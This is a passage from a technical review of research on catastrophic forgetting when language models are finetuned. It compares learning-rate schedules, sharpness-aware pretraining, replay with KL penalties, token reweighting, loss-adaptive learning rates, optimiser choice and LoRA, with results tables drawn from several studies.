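Rofin and colleagues tested their explanation directly but didn't find the expected effect. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps from a checkpoint in the constant-learning-rate phase. One run kept the learning rate at 2e-4, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the change to a different dataset affected the result, or that 2,000 steps were too few. Either is possible, but the test doesn't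 support their explanation.

Capacity could also explain a sudden jump. A model's loss usually falls quickly while the learning rate decays, which suggests that the model is learning details it couldn't learn with larger steps. It might therefore use up its capacity faster during the decay than before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the pretraining and also compare models that fit their pretraining text equally well.

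### Pretraining without decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning rate schedules. One held the rate constant at 3e-4 after warmup. The others lowered it to 10% of the peak or to zero, either throughout the run or only near the end. They then finetuned every model on a Tülu 3 mixture and chose the best finetuning rate for each from a range of 5e-7 to 1e-3.

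Some runs included mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and finetuning that uses selected high-quality text. The table shows the constant-rate model's results relative to the best decaying schedule on each measure, with the last two columns in points.

| Model and training | Validation loss before SFT | Tests before SFT | Tests after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
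| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was worse before finetuning and better after it in all six comparisons. The advantages after finetuning are small, and a 0.3-point difference could easily be noise, but six results in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them. The comparison also favors the decaying schedules, because the constant-rate model is compared with the best of six or seven of them.

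These scores measure how good the finetuned model is, not how much it forgot. The tests before and after finetuning also differ, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the amount of forgetting. A constant-rate model might have done better partly because it learned the new instructions more easily.

Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. Models trained with a decaying learning rate were about two to three times as sharp as models trained with a constant one. The schedule was the only planned difference between these runs, so they are better evidence that decay causes sharpening than the timing in SmolLM3 is.

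The same pattern held for sharpness measured on pretraining text and on finetuning data. The sharpness of the finetuning loss determines whether a step overshoots on the new task, and the sharpness of the loss on old text determines how much that step damages old knowledge. A model with high sharpness on both is therefore at a disadvantage both in learning the new task and in retaining what it knew.

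The link from sharpness to the final result is weaker. Across the seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper models tended to score lower after finetuning, with a correlation of −0.71. With only seven points, this is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.75 in size.

### Pretraining for flatness

A more direct test changes the sharpness without changing the learning rate. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each step works as follows:

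1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters a short distance uphill along that gradient.
3. Compute a new gradient there.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the new gradient.

If the loss rises steeply nearby, the second gradient pushes the parameters towards a flatter region. Each step takes about twice as much computation.

Watts and colleagues pretrained networks with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using SAM or ordinary AdamW. They then finetuned each network on five datasets at learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-2. For each base model, they found the lowest loss on old text that any finetuning run achieved at a given loss on the new task. Differences between base models therefore can't be explained by a badly chosen finetuning rate for one of them.

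Models with 60 million parameters were pretrained on 192 billion tokens, then finetuned on program code. At the same finetuning loss, the loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM pretraining, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. SAM helped least when the finetuning data was the Tülu 3 instructions, which Watts and colleagues attribute to the instructions' similarity to the pretraining text.

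They also varied the learning rate in ordinary AdamW pretraining. Higher peak rates consistently gave a better trade-off between old and new text, even when they were high enough to make the base model worse. A shorter decay also helped. The base model had its lowest loss when the decay took up the last 20% of training, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off after finetuning. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Watts and colleagues found that a constant rate with a short final decay was also better than a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate through most of the run.

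A standard approximation explains why flatness should help. After long pretraining, the gradient of the loss on old text is close to zero, so a small change $\Delta$ to the parameters raises that loss by about

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{base}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa_{\text{old}}(\Delta)$$

where $\kappa_{\text{old}}(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the change. Suppose that finetuning moves two models by a distance of 0.1. If the curvature is 100, the loss rises by 0.5, and if it is 20, the loss rises by 0.1.

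Watts and colleagues measured this curvature along the direction in which finetuning moved the parameters, and found that it was lower after pretraining with SAM or with higher peak learning rates. The approximation usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially at high finetuning learning rates. But Springer and colleagues found that when a 30-million-parameter network was finetuned on news articles, the loss rose far more than the approximation predicted. So curvature at the base model is useful for predicting which model will forget more, but it doesn't reliably predict the amount.

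### SAM in a billion-parameter model

Using SAM for a whole pretraining run would take a lot of compute, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only during the learning rate decay. In the 60-million-parameter network, this preserved much of the benefit while adding about 10% to the compute. They then tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained two copies on 50 billion tokens with the same falling learning rate, one with SAM and one with AdamW.

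The SAM model was slightly worse before finetuning, averaging 42.9 on a set of benchmarks against 43.2 for the comparison model. When both were finetuned to the same loss, the SAM model forgot 31% less with MetaMath as the finetuning data, 22% less with another mathematics dataset and 35% less with Tülu 3. It showed no improvement with a music dataset, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

The two copies had the same number of parameters, the same pretraining and nearly the same initial ability, so a difference in spare capacity can't easily explain the result. Rounding the weights to four bits also did 40% less damage with SAM. Like Gaussian noise, rounding gives the model nothing new to store.

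### Equal fit to the pretraining text

A high learning rate in pretraining could still reduce forgetting only because it keeps the model from fitting the pretraining text closely, which leaves the model with more unused capacity and less to forget. Marek and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation in their English-to-Spanish experiment, because the networks pretrained at different learning rates all had the same loss on English before finetuning.

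The networks pretrained at higher rates still forgot less English, both with and without replay. All the networks were the same size and had learned English equally well by this measure, so the difference must come from how they had learned it. Marek and colleagues didn't decay the learning rate at the end of these runs, so the level of the pretraining rate matters even without decay.

Two networks with equal loss can still use their capacity differently. For example, one might also have memorised useless details of its training text. But that difference would come from the pretraining learning rate, so it would still be an effect of optimisation.

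Watts and colleagues similarly compared SAM with AdamW. At equal pretraining loss, the SAM networks again forgot less, so SAM wasn't just limiting learning as stopping early would. On three of the datasets, the AdamW networks began to do worse after finetuning once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43. The SAM networks kept improving throughout the tested range.

### How much each cause explains

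The 60-million-parameter networks pretrained with SAM and AdamW have the same architecture, and both reached the same loss on program code after finetuning. Finetuning raised the loss on the pretraining data by 0.1 for the SAM network and 0.5 for the AdamW network. Because the architecture can reach this code loss with a rise of only 0.1, limited capacity can account for at most about a fifth of the AdamW network's rise, plus any small difference between the two base models.

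That network had been trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as OLMo-1B at the end of its pretraining. Sharpness is therefore a plausible main cause of the overtraining that Springer and colleagues found in OLMo-1B. Confirming this would require pretraining OLMo-1B again with SAM or a constant learning rate, which would be very expensive.

The limit applies to forgetting in one network, whereas overtraining means that forgetting grows with longer pretraining. The AdamW runs don't isolate the effect of length, because the longer runs mostly used lower peak learning rates. In the 60-million-parameter networks, the peak fell from 1e-3 for the shortest runs to 3e-4 for the longest. Lower peaks increased forgetting, so some of the apparent effect of length must come from the rate. The SAM runs used the same rates as the AdamW runs but showed no such increase in forgetting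 at equal pretraining loss, so overtraining wasn't inevitable at these lengths.

Saturation has better support at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. Marek and colleagues trained their English-saturated network on 17,000 tokens per parameter, more than five times the highest ratio that Watts and colleagues tested. Learning-rate decay also can't explain why smaller networks in the English and Spanish runs forgot more than larger ones with the same pretraining loss, because those networks were trained to a target loss without decay.

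Marek and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, so it might still explain some of that difference. Yano and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because they compare schedules at the same length of pretraining and so can't show whether a model trained at a constant learning rate eventually suffers from overtraining too.

The effects of sharpness and capacity could both be measured by pretraining networks of several sizes for several lengths of time, with AdamW and with SAM, and finetuning them all to the same loss. If forgetting still grew with pretraining length in the SAM networks, and grew sooner in the smaller ones, that growth would be a reasonable estimate of the part due to capacity. If forgetting hardly grew in the SAM networks, sharpness would explain nearly all of overtraining.

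### Opposite effects of a low rate

Finetuning at a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but pretraining at a low rate can increase later forgetting. Both effects are consistent with the stability limit, under which training at a low rate can remain in sharp regions that a high rate would leave. This lets a finetuned model stay close to a sharp base model and keep its abilities, but it also lets a model move into a sharp region during pretraining, where later changes do more damage.

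Many models go through further training after SFT. A low finetuning rate could in principle also leave a model sharper, which might make it forget more in the next stage. These studies don't show whether this happens, because they did no further training after finetuning each base model.

Most developers download a base model and can't change its pretraining, but they can choose a lower finetuning rate if the model went through a long learning rate decay. The decay leaves the model sharper, which makes the same finetuning rate effectively larger. If the model's makers have also published a checkpoint from before the decay, it may be a better starting point for finetuning, even though it scores lower on benchmarks. Yano and colleagues recommend that model makers release such checkpoints for this reason.

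## Experiments that reduce forgetting at a high learning rate

A high learning rate doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. Researchers have reduced forgetting by mixing old text into the finetuning data (replay), by giving hard tokens less weight, and by changing the learning rate during the run. In some of these experiments, forgetting fell even though the network and the learning rate stayed the same, so it must also depend on other things, including what the loss measures. But replay is the only one of these methods that has kept most old knowledge at a constant high learning rate, and that result comes from models with six million parameters.

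### Adding old text to the loss

Replay adds the retention signal that the SFT loss lacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the old text. Marek and colleagues tried two versions of the replay term. One is the ordinary next-token loss on old text. The other is the KL divergence from the base model's predictions to the finetuned model's, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token.

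Developers rarely have a model's pretraining data, but the model can write similar text itself. If the base model $\pi$ wrote the replay text $x$, the two versions are closely related:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\pi}\left[\log p_\pi(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\pi}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the finetuned model, and the second is the next-token loss. Both versions therefore push the model in the same direction on average, but the KL version is less noisy. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two possible tokens, and finetuning hasn't changed the model yet. The KL penalty is then zero and has no effect. The next-token loss pushes the first token's score up by 0.3 if that token appears in the replay text, and down by 0.7 if the second token appears instead. These pushes cancel over many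 samples, but not in a small batch.

Marek and colleagues taught a model with two million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill. When it generated examples of the earlier tasks before starting a new one, and trained on them alongside the new data, it forgot nothing. Self-generated text also prevented forgetting as well as real pretraining text did when the researchers finetuned the 205-million-parameter model on mathematics. The KL penalty prevented slightly more forgetting there than the next-token loss.

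### Replay for a released model

Instruction-tuned models are harder to sample from because they are trained to answer prompts rather than write them. Marek and colleagues worked around this by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document. The model then wrote text like its pretraining data, such as the beginning of a medical article, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

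They finetuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary finetuning made the model better at predicting Verilog code but lowered its average score on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. A KL penalty prevented almost all of this decline, whether the replay text came from Llama itself or from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Using the next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its existing predictions.

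All three old tests are multiple-choice, a format that often shows little damage, so the experiment doesn't establish whether replay preserved the model's ability to follow instructions or write working programs in other languages.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also replaced the missing pretraining data with public text. They finetuned instruction-tuned Qwen models with LoRA on tasks such as simplifying a passage and explaining why two sentences are unrelated. Their method mixes passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, into the finetuning data and adds a KL penalty. They report that this preserved the models' general knowledge without making them worse at learning the new tasks.

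Riemer and colleagues found that next-token training on substitute text helped, but it did harm in the Verilog experiment. They used different models and a different collection of text, and they combined the replay with a KL penalty, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer who has only substitute text would be safer using it for a KL penalty than for next-token training, because the penalty worked in the Verilog experiment.

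A KL penalty doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues added one when they finetuned Qwen2.5-3B on MedCalc at learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 and 2e-5, and it made almost no difference. But they gave it a weight of only 0.001, while Marek and colleagues used 10 in the mathematics experiment. They also applied it without any replay text. A penalty on the new task's own prompts opposes the changes the model has to make, and only indirectly protects its behavior on other tasks. So this result shows that a very weak penalty doesn't help, but it is little evidence about replay.

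### Fast training without the usual forgetting

Marek and colleagues tested whether replay could replace a low learning rate by finetuning their small English models on Spanish. They mixed English and Spanish text in each batch, used one next-token loss for both, and stopped every run at the same Spanish loss. With replay, models trained at a high learning rate reached that loss much sooner and still kept most of their English.

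This comparison uses the same network, learning rate and final loss on the new task, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the model forgets more without replay. It also shows that large steps can reach a solution that keeps the old language. A large step towards Spanish may still damage the model's English, but the English text in the next batch then pushes the model back.

Even with replay, lower learning rates still reduced forgetting, and the network saturated with English could not learn Spanish without losing some English.

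Replay requires extra computation, but usually much less than the extra steps that a very low learning rate needs. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues used replay batches a quarter of the size of the main batches, which adds about 25% to the training computation. A KL divergence penalty requires further computation to run the base model.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues left out old text and changed how much each token of the new answers counts, an idea that came from their bound on forgetting. Their method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by

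$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the token. The formula is a compromise between putting all the weight on the easiest tokens and spreading it evenly, and a larger $\tau$ spreads it more evenly. TALR recalculates the weights at every step and never lets one fall below 0.01. It sets $\tau$ to the median of the average losses of the answers in the batch.

Suppose that an answer contains an easy token with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.05. In ordinary SFT, each token pushes its own score up with a strength of $1-p$, so the hard token pushes 9.5 times as strongly as the easy one. TALR multiplies each push by the token's weight:

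| Setting | Weight of easy token | Weight of hard token | Push from easy token | Push from hard token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| $\tau = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.212 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.010 |

If the model learns the hard token anyway, for example because the surrounding text becomes more familiar, the token's weight rises. At $\tau = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5.

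Lin and colleagues compared TALR with several other methods on MedCalc. L2 regularisation penalises distance from the original weights. FLOW gives whole examples less weight if the base model finds them hard, and fixes those weights before training. Wise-FT is their name for averaging the base model's weights with the finetuned model's. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent:

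| Method | Learning rate | MedCalc | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1e-6 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 5e-6 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 5e-6 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 5e-6 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 5e-6 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Model averaging | 5e-6 | 40.1 | 64.4 |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, TALR raised the general score by 12 points and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.6. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B, which scored seven points higher on the general tests with TALR than without it, and slightly higher on MedCalc (58.3% against 57.8%). TALR raised Qwen2.5-3B's general score by 21.5 points but lowered its MedCalc score by four, so that model may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

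TALR's smaller loss weights probably reduce forgetting mainly by changing the direction of each step rather than its length, because Adam cancels any uniform reduction in the gradients. If so, two runs with steps of about the same length can forget different amounts because their steps point in different directions.

Lowering the learning rate alone still worked much better. Ordinary SFT at 1e-6 scored less than a point below TALR at 5e-6 on MedCalc, but 19 points above it on the general tests. It also beat model averaging at 5e-6 on both. On MedCalc, averaging undid too much of what the models had learned.

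The choice of $\tau$ is a weak point. When Lin and colleagues fixed it at 1 for Qwen3-4B, the MedCalc score was only 21.7%, which they attribute to hard tokens having too little weight. But any $\tau$ below 1 would give hard tokens even less weight, so the explanation works only if the method's automatic choice was usually above 1. That would be surprising, because the models were already nearly certain of most tokens in this dataset.

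### A learning rate that follows the loss

Reweighting makes a model learn less when the hard tokens are the ones it needs to learn. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* with TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors. Qwen3-4B correctly answered 53.5% of the paper's multiple-choice questions before finetuning and 83.5% after ordinary SFT, but only 62.5% after TALR.

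Their own method, FINCH, keeps every token's weight at one and lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. It rests on a bound for plain gradient descent. If the current batch has a loss of $\mathcal{L}_i$, one step at a rate of $\eta_i$ raises the loss on old text by at most

$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

The square root appears because the gradient can't be larger than a constant times the square root of the loss. To keep the leading term constant, FINCH sets

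$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i + \epsilon}},\; 5 \times 10^{-5}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i$ is a running average of recent losses. With $\eta_{\text{base}}$ at 1e-5, the learning rate is 5e-6 at a loss of 4, 1e-5 at a loss of 1, and 5e-5 once the loss has fallen to 0.04. The rate therefore rises during the run, whereas the usual schedules lower it.

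Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on the invented authors, on chemistry questions and on following instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. Each table cell gives the score on the new task, in per cent, followed by the average change on these four tests, in points. For Galician, the score is how often a judge model rated the finetuned model's language above the base model's, adjusted for ties.

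| Task and model | Ordinary SFT | SFT, low rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 83.3, +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3, −9.0 | 69.5, −1.4 | 84.3, −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 65.0, −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8, −9.6 | 51.7, −0.1 | 56.7, +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 90.0, −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0, −8.5 | 94.0, −1.8 | 98.5, −0.5 |

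The losses in the ordinary SFT column total 61.9 points and those in the FINCH column total 3.9, which gives the paper's figure of 93% less forgetting. But Prashant and colleagues report no ordinary run with the same average learning rate as FINCH. They chose the ordinary runs by new-task score alone, from peak rates of up to 1e-4, twice FINCH's maximum. Some of the 93% reduction could therefore come from a lower learning rate rather than from adjusting the rate according to the loss.

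The losses in the low-rate column add up to 4.9 points, so a low rate on the usual schedule already reduced forgetting by 92%. FINCH's main advantage was that it learned more, by about ten points on average. But the low-rate runs trained for at most five epochs. On the authors dataset, that is about 1,100 steps with batches of 16, compared with the 12,600 steps that Lin and colleagues used on MedCalc. With more epochs, the low-rate runs might have learned as much as FINCH.

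Even so, FINCH is good evidence that the timing of large steps matters, because it learned as much as ordinary SFT in the same number of epochs and forgot far less. Taking small steps first and larger ones later may cause less forgetting than the reverse, which fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that features drift most in the first steps. The theory is less helpful here, because its bound depends on the overall scale of the gradients, and AdamW, the optimiser used in these experiments, removes that scale. A useful control would raise the learning rate over the same range on a fixed schedule, regardless of the loss.

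Prashant and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradients. Cutting the limit from 1 to 0.01 barely changed anything for Qwen3-4B. At 0.001, forgetting fell from 9.6 points to 7.1, but the new-task score fell from 83.5% to 71.8%. The limit probably had to be so low because of Adam. In a model with four billion parameters, a gradient with a total length of 0.001 has a typical entry of about 1.6e-8, close to the constant of 1e-8 that Adam adds by default to the denominator of its update. Smaller gradients start to shorten Adam's steps only at about that size, so very strong clipping acts like a lower learning rate.

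Part of the forgetting in the ordinary runs may be a change in style. After ordinary SFT on the authors dataset, the average length of Qwen3-4B's IFEval answers fell from 1,721 characters to 572, and a short answer can easily miss an instruction about length or format. The IFEval scores may also be noisy. In the Galician runs with Llama-3-8B, every change in the IFEval score is a multiple of about 4.2 points, which would fit a test with only 24 questions.

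Model averaging did surprisingly badly in these experiments. On the authors dataset, the averaged Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points on the old tests, compared with 9.6 for ordinary SFT. Averaging halves the change to the weights, so choosing its settings by new-task score probably favoured runs that had moved the weights much further. Averaging might do much better if researchers chose the learning rate with forgetting in mind.

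### The choice of optimiser

Each finetuning step depends on the optimiser as well as the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as one matrix and spreads every update over almost all of that matrix's directions. The study pretrained one copy of GPT-2-small with each optimiser, then finetuned each copy with each optimiser on mathematics, instructions and code, over a range of learning rates.

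In every case, the optimiser from pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning new text and retaining old text. Plain SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more at the same new-task loss. The comparisons included many learning rates, so a badly chosen rate for one optimiser probably doesn't explain the differences. Capacity can't explain them either, since finetuning started from the same network each time.

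The proposed explanation concerns the inputs that a layer receives when the model reads pretraining text. If finetuning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the loss on old text rises roughly in proportion to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\Delta W x\|^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. This is the average squared change in the layer's output. Pretraining with AdamW makes these inputs sparser than pretraining with Muon does, meaning that more of their values are close to zero. Changing a weight that reads a value near zero hardly affects the output. A finetuning update therefore does less damage if its shape suits the inputs that pretraining produced, and the paper proves, under strong simplifying assumptions, that an optimiser of the same family comes close to the best shape.

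The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW. Finetuning it on MetaMathQA gave a better trade-off with AdamW than with Muon. The researchers couldn't run the opposite test because they had no suitable model of similar size pretrained with Muon. Most developers who finetune with AdamW are probably already using the optimizer their model was pretrained with, so the result matters mainly for newer models pretrained with Muon.

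The matching optimiser may have a disadvantage for those models. GPT-2 reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW before finetuning, but when each model was finetuned on mathematics with the optimiser used to pretrain it, the Muon model's trade-off was slightly worse. In a separate experiment with normal and shuffled text, the model trained with Muon memorised more of the shuffled text and less of the normal text than the one trained with AdamW. Muon may therefore tend to make models memorise examples before learning their patterns, which would hurt performance on a small finetuning dataset.

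### LoRA and its learning rate

The change that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) claimed that LoRA learns less than full finetuning but also forgets less. Researchers have since reported the opposite, but several of the comparisons used an unsuitable learning rate for LoRA.

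The same learning rate changes a model much less with LoRA than with full finetuning. $B$ normally starts at zero, and each entry of the change $BA$ is a sum of products of small numbers. If the entries of $A$ are about 0.02 and training has moved those of $B$ by 0.001, an entry of $BA$ at rank 16 is at most about 0.00032 before any scaling factor, whereas full finetuning could have moved the weight by 0.001 directly. Prashant and colleagues therefore tried rates from 2e-4 to 2e-1 for LoRA, while their highest rate for full finetuning was 1e-4.

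In the mathematics experiment where LoRA learned less and forgot more, Marek and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-5 for every method. That rate suited full finetuning, where they wanted little forgetting, but was probably too low for LoRA. The result doesn't show how LoRA would have done at its best rate.

Lin and colleagues appear to have made the same choice on MedCalc. Their LoRA models averaged only 18.1% at 1e-6 and 26.6% at 5e-6, while ordinary SFT scored over 50%, so they had hardly learned the task. Gemma3-4B's general score with LoRA was 12.41% at both rates, far below the 67.3% it scored with ordinary SFT at 1e-6. The two LoRA runs learned different amounts but had the same large loss, which looks more like a problem with the answer format or the test than gradual forgetting.

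Prashant and colleagues used a separate range of learning rates and found a pattern close to the 2024 claim. LoRA forgot less than ordinary SFT in all six of their settings and learned less in four. On the authors dataset, for example, Llama-3-8B scored 82.0% with LoRA and lost 5.3 points on the old tests, while with ordinary SFT it scored 83.3% and lost 9.0 points. But they chose each run by its new-task score alone, and neighbouring LoRA rates differed by a factor of ten, so the reported runs may not include either method's best trade-off.

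*Optimizer-Model Consistency* has the fairest comparison of full finetuning and LoRA, made over a range of learning rates. Full finetuning did better in both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, under settings close to those of Biderman and colleagues. In GPT-2, LoRA also did better at higher ranks, which make it more like full finetuning. If restricting the change to a few directions protected old abilities, lower ranks should have done better.

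Very small adapters don't prevent forgetting either. Riemer and colleagues found that adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model could still degrade its abilities catastrophically, even when trained on small datasets for few steps. Preventing this with a KL penalty does take less memory with LoRA, because switching the adapter off gives the base model's predictions without loading a second copy of the model.
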